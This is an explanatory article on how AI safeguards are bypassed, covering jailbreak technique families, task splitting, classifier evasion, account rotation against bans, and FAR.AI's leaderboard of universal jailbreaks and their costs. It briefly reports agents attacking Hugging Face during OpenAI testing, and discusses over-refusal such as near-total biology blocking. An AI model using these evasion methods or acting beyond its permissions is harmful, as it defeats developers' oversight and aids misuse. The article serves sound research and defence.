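# Bypassing AI safeguards with prompts and agent scaffolding, and the spread of these techniques to non-state actors

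## What safeguards are and what it means to bypass them

Large language models are programs, trained on large amounts of text, that answer questions, write software and increasingly operate other programs for a user. People can also use these abilities to write ransomware, commit fraud or spy on a ministry. Companies that sell access to the strongest models therefore train them to refuse such requests, and add filters, account rules and monitoring. Any such measure is a safeguard (journalists often write "guardrail"). No safeguard is completely reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, concludes that developers still cannot fully prevent models from doing even well-known and overtly harmful things, such as giving instructions for a crime.

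A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It is like a caller persuading a bank clerk to read out a stranger's balance, which the clerk could already see. Kumari explains in *Explained* (2026), a newspaper guide to the subject, that a jailbreak is not in itself a hack. The harm depends on what the model can do and what it can reach. A plain chatbot produces text, while a model with access to company databases and software tools can also act on those systems.

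### The layers of protection

Anthropic lists four layers of safeguards around Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026: safety training, classifiers, access controls and monitoring after the fact. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the largest developers, distinguishes safeguards in the model itself from safeguards in the system around it. Of Anthropic's four, only safety training is in the model. The distinction matters when a developer publishes a model, because others can then run it without the safeguards around it.

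Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. People rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the highly rated ones. Developers also attack the model, collect the prompts that produced harmful answers, and train it to handle those too. The resulting tendency to refuse applies to everything in the conversation, whatever the subject. But developers need specific examples of failure to train against, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so the model may seldom refuse requests that use an untried technique or a language that is rare in the training data. The model also cannot reliably identify who is asking or link a request to what the same person asked in a separate conversation. Users can exploit this by task splitting, which means dividing a harmful project into parts that each look harmless and asking for them one at a time.

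Some developers intervene earlier by filtering dangerous material out of the training text, since a prompt can hardly draw out what a model never learned. But sorting so much text is expensive and error-prone, and filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

Classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined Anthropic's earlier arrangement, in which one classifier checked only requests and another only answers. Attackers got past the request classifier by scattering fragments of a question through harmless material. They got past the answer classifier by having the model reply in terms that made sense only alongside the question. The paper's remedy was a single classifier that checks the answer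 together with the request as the model produces the answer. Testers then found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. That is about half the rate, but two weaknesses are very few to base a comparison on, and the two systems were guarding different models.

Checking every exchange this closely takes a lot of computing, so Cunningham and colleagues put a lighter check first. This is a probe, a small calculation on numbers the model already produces internally as it writes, which they trained to detect signs of harmful content. Exchanges that the probe flags go on to a heavier check, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The whole system flagged 0.05 per cent of Anthropic's real traffic.

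A classifier covers only the harms its makers had in mind. Anthropic, for example, excludes cryptocurrency wallet theft and fraud and scams without malware from the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, although other classifiers cover some of these harms. A harder problem is that the text of a request often does not show whether the request is legitimate. Firms hire specialists to break into their networks and report the weak points, and those specialists ask a model for much the same help as an attacker would. Such work is called dual use because it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic distinguishes between the two by who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Its classifiers cannot establish either, so the company blocks the riskier dual-use requests for everyone, including honest professionals.

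Access controls limit who can use a model. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. This kind of control checks identity but reveals little about what an approved customer then does. It also depends on a reliable identity check. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on both models, which required Anthropic to keep out foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

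Monitoring after the fact means reviewing past use for patterns of abuse. Because it can cover many conversations over weeks, it has the best chance of piecing together a task that somebody split up. By then the user has the answers. The company can close the account and improve its filters, but it cannot take back what the model gave out. The delay may matter more with models that take actions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers on catching a model's own misbehaviour, warns that a recorded block does not confirm that the work stopped or that anybody undid the earlier steps. This warning applies equally to deliberate misuse.

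Engineers call the stacking of layers defence in depth. Two layers that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their misses were independent. Often, though, the misses are related. For example, a harmful request that resembles routine security work may get past both the trained model and the classifier. Adding a layer helps more reliably when the layers draw on different signals, and Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers could do better in combination than either did alone.

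### What counts as a jailbreak, and what it is worth

The people involved disagree about when a safeguard has failed. In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted useful information on hacking, chemistry and explosives from Fable 5, and posted screenshots. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. This definition combines whether a prompt got past a safeguard with whether the answer was useful, and the two are easier to judge separately.

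That worth is called uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means available to them. If a home cook would have found the same recipe in a library book, the model gave no uplift. Uplift can also change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If an attacker could have tricked a model into finding the flaw then, before any other tool did, the model would have given a great deal of uplift. The same trick would give none today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

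Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, but studies define "most" differently. Cunningham and colleagues require a majority of the test requests, while FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, requires more than three quarters in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). On a test of eight requests, the majority rule requires five successes and FAR.AI's rule requires seven, so different testers' totals of universal jailbreaks are not directly comparable. Many jailbreaks are narrower and unlock a single behaviour. According to Anthropic, those reported for Fable 5 up to the end of June 2026 unlocked only behaviour that the company had blocked out of caution. Developers have begun to agree on a scale for grading jailbreaks, which Tom's Hardware describes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026).

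### Agents, scaffolds and open-weight models

An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps instead of only answering. For example, an agent asked about a weekend in Lisbon searches for flights, compares prices, fills in the booking form and checks that the confirmation arrived, whereas a chatbot only lists some flights. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that makes this possible. It gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop, returning the result of each step so that the model can choose the next. It may also coordinate several agents at once. In the Lisbon example, the scaffold opens the airline's website when the model calls for it and stores the travel dates.

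The layers of safeguards are harder to apply to agents, because an agent can do harmful work and still give a harmless-looking final answer. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured unsafe behaviour in an agent's planning, memory, tool use and final message. Some defences made the final message safe but left the earlier stages compromised. The experiments used two small models, of about four and eight billion parameters, so they show that the problem exists but not how large it is in the leading commercial systems.

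With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. The downloaded model retains its safety training, but users can remove it by training the model further on harmful examples. The developer has no user accounts to close and cannot recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. If that holds, safeguards on a closed model provide only a limited delay before people with the skill and hardware to run and modify a large model can get similar capabilities without those safeguards.

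### Two problems that resemble jailbreaking

In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction for a recruiter's AI system to approve it. This deceives the recruiter, who is the system's user.

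Models have also broken into outside systems without any user asking them to. In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The evaluation organisation METR described the attack that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Specialists also blur the distinction between prompt injection and bypassing safeguards. Bengio and colleagues chart success rates for "prompt injection" as evidence of how often attackers get past safeguards, and the German news site heise followed that usage in its article *AI Safety Report 2026*. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers bypass safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts, but the preceding sentence is about prompt injection, so it is unclear which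 kind of attack the figure covers. The categories do overlap, and Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets a model or agent past an explicit safety policy, which seems a workable rule.

### Who tries to get past safeguards

State intelligence services want secrets, and sometimes the means to sabotage. They have salaried specialists, their own tools and time to wait, so a model may mainly save them labour. Non-state actors are all those not acting for a government. Organised criminals want money and will pay for a tool that earns back its cost. Hacktivists attack for a political cause and want attention, so defacing a website may be enough for them. Terrorist groups want fear and casualties, and may have nobody with the technical training their plans require. Lone individuals have the most varied motives, from curiosity to grievance, and the fewest resources,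 so in principle a model could make the most difference to them.

Money and staff only partly indicate what any of these actors can do. Anthropic distinguishes expertise in the harmful field from expertise in using language models, and a person can have one without the other. An experienced network intruder may be bad at prompting, and a hobbyist who bypasses safeguards for sport may have no idea how to use the result. Persistence also matters. Bengio and colleagues expect that removing a dangerous open-weight model from a hosting site will significantly hinder many casual misusers, though motivated ones can look for copies elsewhere.

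The categories of state and non-state actor also overlap. A contractor may break into networks for a ministry and also sell stolen data privately. A student may break into networks for a state-backed programme, for pay or for practice. The company that runs the model sees an account and its prompts, and if it cannot establish a user's nationality, it will often have trouble establishing who employs them. Attributing a case of misuse to a particular class of actor therefore requires evidence from outside the conversation.

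### Kinds of evidence

A jailbreak leads to serious harm only if the safeguards fail, someone who would do harm learns how to make them fail, and the help that person gets is good enough to use. Different kinds of evidence bear on each condition.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why would a safeguard fail at all? | How often it fails in practice |
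| Controlled tests | How often does a given technique get past a given model? | Whether anyone outside the laboratory uses it |
| Trials with people (uplift studies) | How much better do people do with the model than without it? | Whether real offenders resemble the volunteers |
| Case reports | What has somebody done with a model? | How common such cases are |
| Recovered prompt logs | What did the user ask, and what did the model do at each step? | How people work who leave no logs behind |
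| Measurements of availability | How easily and cheaply can a newcomer get hold of a technique? | Whether the newcomer succeeds with it |

Much of the material comes from parties with a stake in it. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that opened a public tracker of AI hazards in December, says that much of the leading laboratories' own test data remains private. Gray Swan also runs private evaluations for those laboratories, though it says it funds the public ones itself. Case reports cover only the misuse that a company noticed and chose to disclose. Bengio and colleagues found that, for most risks, there is limited systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are, so a count of published cases is better read as a minimum than as a rate.

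## Why safety-trained models still assist harmful tasks

A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Developers teach it to refuse harmful requests later, when it already has most of its knowledge and skills, including dangerous ones. The main theories of why refusals fail start from this order of events.

### Competing aims and uneven coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a user can write a request that the model cannot refuse without failing at the first two.

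The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Safety training uses far fewer and less varied examples than the training that gave the model its abilities, so the model can understand some kinds of input, such as text in an unusual encoding, without having learned to refuse harmful requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 by removing the element that was supposed to make a technique succeed. One technique used an instruction that made a refusal an unlikely way to continue. It got past GPT-4 on seven of 32 harmful requests, compared with two when a neutral instruction replaced the original and one when no technique was used. To test mismatched generalisation, they used encoded requests. The older GPT-3.5 mostly could not read them, while GPT-4 could, and answered about a third. Because the more capable model had a weakness that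 the less capable one lacked, Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem. Each new ability needs matching safety training, and the conflict between aims comes from what developers reward, whatever the model's size.

The confirmation was indirect, because the researchers could not see inside these 2023 models or inspect their training data. Models have since become much better at refusing plainly harmful requests. But in a September 2026 survey of 116 attacks and 63 defences, Mia and colleagues found that refusing such requests does not make a model robust against someone trying to get past its safeguards. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) shows the gap in a small reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers). Two versions with extra safety training gave no unsafe answers to openly harmful requests,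 but when they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments, 18 per cent of one version's answers and 45 per cent of the other's were unsafe. Mismatched generalisation predicts roughly this pattern, since the extra training helped most with requests that resembled it.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still lists the same two failures. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and adds that the specific reasons particular jailbreaks defeat safeguards remain poorly understood. That seems fair, because the two categories are broad enough to fit almost any jailbreak afterwards but cannot be used to predict which technique will work on which model.

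### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A more specific theory is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) a model writes and leaves the rest of its answer much as it was. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued for this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

Qi and colleagues also tested models without safety training. One such version of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2 and 16 per cent, depending on the phrase. The model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining usually go on declining. Safety training can therefore get good results by teaching little more than the opening. The researchers then compared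 models with and without safety training, token by token, on harmful text, and found that they differed mainly at the start. When the opening was already harmful, the safety-trained models often continued with harmful text.

This also helps to explain why safety training is so easy to remove from an open-weight model. In the same paper, six small training updates on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88 per cent, and the largest changes were in the first few tokens.

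Qi and colleagues attributed the concentration of safety training on a response's early tokens to the training examples, since people rarely write a refusal that begins halfway through a harmful answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive corrections from many positions in the response, while late tokens contribute only their own corrections.

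Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical account in which training teaches a model little where it already predicts the right token. Suppose that, before safety training, the model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε some way into a refusal. They prove that when safety training starts, the sensitivity of that prediction to a change in the parameters is below C√(2ε), where C is a constant. If the probability is 99 per cent, ε is 0.01 and the limit is about 14 per cent of C, so training can barely move the prediction. But the average probabilities they measured in two Llama models settled at around 0.5. At that value the limit is C itself, so there is no reduction. An average of 0.5 can hide many near-certain tokens, so the effect may well be real, but the proof describes an idealised model and the measurements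 support only the direction of the effect.

Later work has shown that this shallowness is not fixed. Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that start harmfully and then turn back to a refusal, and these models resisted several common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the training order instead. Its method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, averaged over three models.

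Depth may not be enough, though. Lyu and colleagues found that a model tends to continue whatever has begun at any point in an answer, so it can produce harmful text even after a long and proper refusal. They conclude that training should teach a model to recover wherever harmful text appears. Reasoning before answering does not solve the problem either. According to *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), a flawed premise in a model's reasoning can lead it to a harmful answer, though training on such premises helped models recover.

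It is hard to tell how far the theory applies to today's leading commercial models, because most of the direct measurements come from open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. *ShallowDefend* (2026), from October, still describes current safety training as shallow, but it bases this on Qi and colleagues' paper from two years earlier. Its remedy is to have the model assess a request before committing to a decision, which spreads the effect of training across the assessment. However, overwriting the decision still changed how safe the reply was.

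### Detecting harm without refusing

A jailbroken model sometimes still detects that a request is harmful, although both theories could suggest that it doesn't. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the numbers that three small open-weight models compute internally as they read. They found one pattern that tracked whether a request was harmful and another that tracked whether the model would refuse.

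To separate the harmfulness pattern from the refusal pattern, the researchers asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm. Artificially strengthening the harmfulness pattern tended to make the model answer yes, while strengthening the refusal pattern tended to make it answer no, because refusals also begin with "no". Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal pattern but left the harmfulness pattern largely intact. *HARC* (2026) found the same separation in five families of models, but its claim that certain jailbreaks succeed by exploiting this separation is a hypothesis. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal sign of harm becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer.

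Developers can use this by adding a probe, like those Cunningham and colleagues put in front of their heavier classifier, to detect the sign of harm even when the model does not act on it. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness pattern. Probes offer little protection with open-weight models, though, since somebody who has deliberately removed a model's refusals is unlikely to install one.

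### The main families of technique

Most jailbreaks belong to a handful of families, and many combine several.

False claims of permission exploit the conflict between helping users and avoiding harm. The user claims a profession, research purpose or authorisation that would make the request legitimate, and the model is supposed to help people who really have one. Role-play and fictional framing exploit the same conflict by presenting the harmful content as part of a story or a character's role, so that refusing also means failing to follow a creative instruction.

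Disguised form means putting a request into a language, encoding or format that the model understands but that safety training hardly covered. This is the simplest case of mismatched generalisation. Gradual escalation starts with a harmless request and moves towards a harmful one in small steps. It exploits the model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier messages, as well as checks that look at only one message at a time.

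Task splitting hides the harmful aim entirely, so the model may be right to answer each request. In automated search, software (often another language model) generates and tests many variations until one works. The search has to find only one gap in the developer's safeguards, which must cover an enormous range of possible inputs. However, Mia and colleagues note that such methods can need many queries and often transfer poorly to strongly trained models.

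Wei and colleagues found that combinations of jailbreak techniques were much more effective than single techniques. Training a model against each technique separately may not protect it against combinations of them.

### Why dual use is the hardest case

With dual-use work, often nobody could tell from the text alone whether a model ought to refuse a request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came out of work in which scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about either procedure could come from a pharmacologist or from someone who intends harm. As with network testing, the same request can be lawful or criminal depending on who sends it and with what permission. A more intelligent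 model would still lack those facts, as would a human expert who saw only the text.

When a model judges a user's intent from wording, whether it helps depends on how the request is phrased. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows this with OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse according to apparent intent. Asked in two phrasings for the same technical information about igniting a pyrotechnic material, o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other.

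Their alternative is to judge the answer instead of the person. During training, a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and the model's reward is the product of the two scores. A very helpful but clearly dangerous answer scores 0.9 × 0 = 0. A safe answer in general terms might score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and a curt refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. This makes the conflict that Wei and colleagues described less severe, because no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero. The conflict remains for answers with intermediate safety scores. A fully helpful answer that the grader considers somewhat unsafe could score 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, which still beats the safe answer's 0.5. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5. In a controlled comparison on prompts from ChatGPT traffic, Yuan and colleagues found the method safer than refusal training on dual-use requests and about equally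 safe on malicious ones.

Later models still handle such requests unevenly. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of three requests. Each set kept the task the same but made the apparent intent benign, ambiguous or malicious, and counted as safe only if all three answers were safe. Models with similar average safety differed considerably on this stricter measure, and small changes in wording could make the answer to an ambiguous request unsafe. Answers in general terms, the usual compromise, often still revealed something useful. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and helped with that were much less likely to be unsafe.

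The ranking of models warrants some caution because GPT-5.4 wrote the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and those two models came first and joint second for helpfulness within safe limits. The test is also limited because its malicious requests are recognisably malicious, while a real offender can send the benign version. A model that responded perfectly to stated intent would do well on the benchmark but would still help anyone who lied about their purpose.

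### Why safe parts do not make a safe whole

Task splitting divides a harmful project into requests that many people make for innocent reasons. In the same way, a couple planning a secret wedding can order the cake, the flowers and the hall from different businesses, none of which could tell that a wedding is about to take place. Whether a project is harmful can depend on how its parts fit together and what the user adds, so a safeguard that judges each answer separately may be right every time and still not prevent the harm. It could block the parts as well, but it would then refuse many innocent users.

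*LLM Censorship* (2023) made this argument in general form and concluded that better detection of forbidden text would not solve the problem. It recommended treating it as a computer security problem, which means managing and containing risks as well as filtering. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, extended the argument to several models. Many harmful projects combine difficult but innocent tasks, which a strong model with good safeguards will help with, and easy but harmful ones, which a weak model with poor safeguards can manage. The strong model never has to produce a harmful answer, so even perfect safety training would not prevent this kind of misuse.

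They tested the idea on the task of writing deliberately insecure software. The most striking pair of models succeeded 43 per cent of the time, while neither model managed more than about 3 per cent alone. Another weak model succeeded about a quarter of the time alone and reached only 31 per cent with the best partner. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4 graded the results.

Splitting a task also requires a person or program that knows enough about the project to divide it into sensible parts, notice when a part is wrong and put the results together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that splitting gave only a modest gain on its cybersecurity questions, smaller than on its biology questions. Monitoring can counter splitting by looking at many requests together, but this fails if the user spreads the parts over several accounts or companies.

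### False alarms and the safety margin

A developer that cannot reliably tell lawful requests from criminal ones has to choose between refusing more lawful requests and assisting with more criminal ones. The choice is harder because malicious requests are rare. As a hypothetical example, if 100 of every 1,000,000 requests were malicious, a classifier that caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of the rest would catch 99 malicious requests but also flag about 5,000 harmless ones.

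| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

The classifier blocks about 5,100 requests, of which only 99, or roughly 2 per cent, are blocked correctly. Legitimate requests are so numerous that even a small error rate on them accounts for nearly all the blocks. Even if the false-alarm rate were cut to a tenth of its current level, only about one block in six would be correct, so a block is weak evidence about the person who triggered it.

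The developer can also make the classifier more or less sensitive. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99.9 per cent of malicious requests but flags 5 per cent of legitimate ones. It blocks about 45,000 more legitimate requests per million and stops, on average, 0.9 more malicious ones, so about 50,000 more legitimate requests are blocked for each additional malicious one stopped. That trade-off might be reasonable if it prevents an epidemic, but absurd if it only prevents a defaced website.

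When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 at the start of July 2026, it explained that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls this band of blocked requests a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers than in any earlier launch. The margin mostly covers what Anthropic classes as low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, along with some plainly benign work. It can also limit the harm from a jailbreak, because one that gets slightly past the classifier may reach only material inside the margin.

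Stricter safeguards also hinder honest users. After outside researchers reported a way round the safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted routine coding and debugging more often. A less capable model answers the blocked requests, which softens the effect. Anthropic had been stricter still in biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 93 per cent to 56 per cent when refusals counted as wrong answers.

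In August Anthropic narrowed the biology margin, and in its tests the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85 per cent. The company did this by rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice and retraining it, rather than only changing a setting. A classifier that distinguishes better can divert fewer harmless requests and also miss fewer harmful ones, but the 85 per cent figure does not show how many harmful requests get through. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

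### How repeated tries change the odds

A safeguard that blocks nearly every attempt can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

If a technique works 1 per cent of the time, 100 independent tries have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real tries are not independent, so the actual chance can be higher or lower. A 1 per cent average can mean that a technique always works on one request in 100 and never on the others, in which case 100 tries at the same request are no better than one. In Wei and colleagues' tests, one popular role-play prompt got past GPT-4 on three quarters of the 32 requests and past Claude v1.3 on none, so repeating it to Claude would probably have failed. People also learn from refusals and change their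 approach, which raises their chance of success. In the same tests, at least one of 28 techniques worked against each model on every request.

Account bans lower the chance of success by limiting the number of tries. If each failed try carries a 5 per cent chance that the company closes the account, the user gets about 17 tries on average, and the chance of succeeding before a ban falls from 63 to about 17 per cent. Using six accounts in turn raises it to 67 per cent, so the effectiveness of bans depends largely on how hard it is to get a new account.

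Companies cannot just ban accounts faster, because false alarms would lead them to ban legitimate users. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, a legitimate user will trigger an average of one alarm every 200 requests, and security professionals and biologists will trigger many more. Repeated alarms on one account are better evidence of misuse than a single alarm, but these professionals will have repeated alarms too. With open-weight models, only the user's time and hardware limit the number of attempts.

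## Controlled tests of how well safeguards hold

In a controlled test, researchers collect harmful requests, apply jailbreak techniques to each one, send the results to a model, and have a judge decide which answers count as safeguard failures. The judge is usually another language model, because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers. The researchers also limit how many attempts, conversational turns or dollars the attacker may use. The choice of requests, techniques, judge and limits affects the attack success rate, so two careful teams can publish very different figures for the same model.

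### How the design of a test changes its result

The choice of requests alone can make safeguards look adequate or poor. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that 40 per cent of models refused more than four fifths of the questions in one set of harmful biology questions, but only 15 per cent did so in another. A set of openly harmful requests is easier for models than a set of dual-use questions, where answering is not always clearly a failure.

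A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests. Scale AI's *Fortress* avoids this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless counterpart and scoring models on both. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which tracks refusals in biology, found that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless questions.

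How well safeguards hold depends on the attack used. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested ten commercial models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Direct requests succeeded 33.8 per cent of the time, compared with 86.0 per cent for one published attack technique. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, a security vendor, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

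A judge can wrongly count a harmless answer as a success for the attacker, or it can miss a harmful one. Let p be the true success rate, f the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly counts, and m the share of harmful answers that it misses. The measured success rate is p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, had people check 600 of their automated judge's verdicts. They estimated that the judge counted 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of successful ones. At those rates, a true success rate of 0.1 per cent would appear as about 2.4 per cent, and a true rate of 50 per cent as about 39 per cent. The two errors cancel out at a true rate of about 9 per cent, so the judge can make a very robust model look worse than it is and a weak one look better.

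Budgets also limit which attacks a test can include. Repeatedly adjusting an attack in response to one model's answers costs more than trying a fixed attack on a few requests. Researchers who want to compare many attacks on many models therefore tend to choose fixed attacks, which leaves out some of the most effective methods.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI launched a public ranking of how well leading models' safeguards resist attack. It is the most detailed recent comparison of commercial systems with their filters in place. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 attack techniques, mostly from publications, code repositories and online forums, with a few of their own. They adapted the techniques instead of copying published prompts because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks.

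Software then combined the techniques. More than 100 million combinations were possible, so the researchers tried 1,000 that the software assembled at random and 500 that one experienced tester specified. Each combination was fixed in advance, so the follow-up messages that some included were not adapted to the model's first answer.

The 360 harmful requests covered five domains equally: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half stated a plainly harmful aim. The other half asked for specific technical information, and two outside experts rated each one for feasibility and for how clearly it served misuse. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where legitimate and harmful work overlap more. All four leading models normally refused the requests. When the researchers put each request directly to each model ten times, they got a harmful answer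 in only 17 of 1,440 model-request pairs. Fifteen of those 17 involved Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

The researchers screened the combinations in stages because running every one on every request would have been too expensive. A combination had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on more than three quarters of all 72. If attempts are independent, a combination that works on 75 per cent of requests has about a 97 per cent chance of passing the first screen, so the screening probably lost few good candidates.

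| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, without success |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, without success |

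The table counts a combination if it was universal in at least one domain. Many combinations share techniques and some are close variants, so there are fewer separate weaknesses than the totals of 448 and 249.

Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, about 6 per cent of the random combinations and 77 per cent of the expert's were universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2 and 46 per cent. But the expert mostly succeeded in the same domains as random search (the correlation across ten pairings of model and domain was 0.93). A low-effort random search may therefore be a good way to find a model's weakest domains, at least when it finds anything.

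Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both weaker in some domains than in others. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on either model. The expert had found ten in biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 but found none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened its safeguards in biology but not in the other domains.

This result is harder to interpret because the judge missed a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology. If it missed them evenly, a technique that worked on every biology request would score about 67 per cent, below the threshold. The misses cannot have been that even, because the same method found the ten on Grok 4.3. Still, finding none in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the judge missed only 11 per cent.

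The check on the judge was also slightly biased in the judge's favour. Without seeing the earlier verdicts, reviewers re-examined the 84 answers on which the judge and a human labeller had disagreed. Changing a label in that group could only increase agreement, which rose from 86 to 89 per cent. The check included no successful jailbreaks of the Anthropic or OpenAI models, so it could not show how often the judge would miss such jailbreaks.

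#### What the dollar figures mean

The headline cost is the amount the researchers spent on random search against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. It includes the model developer's charges for queries, but not the cost of building FAR.AI's tools or replacing an account that a developer closes after thousands of suspicious requests.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, states that an attack costing $58 drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical results do not support this, because Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology. The announcement also gives a cost of $24 for cyber, Grok's cheapest domain.

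In an appendix, Timm and colleagues estimate the cost differently. They imagine an attacker who wants a single jailbreak and stops after confirming that it works reliably, which takes about 100 requests. The estimate is roughly:

cost = price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

It also corrects for near-duplicate candidates. By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and excluding biology. The ranking of models stays the same, but cyber goes from Grok's cheapest domain to its most expensive of the four, so the ranking is much more reliable than any particular price.

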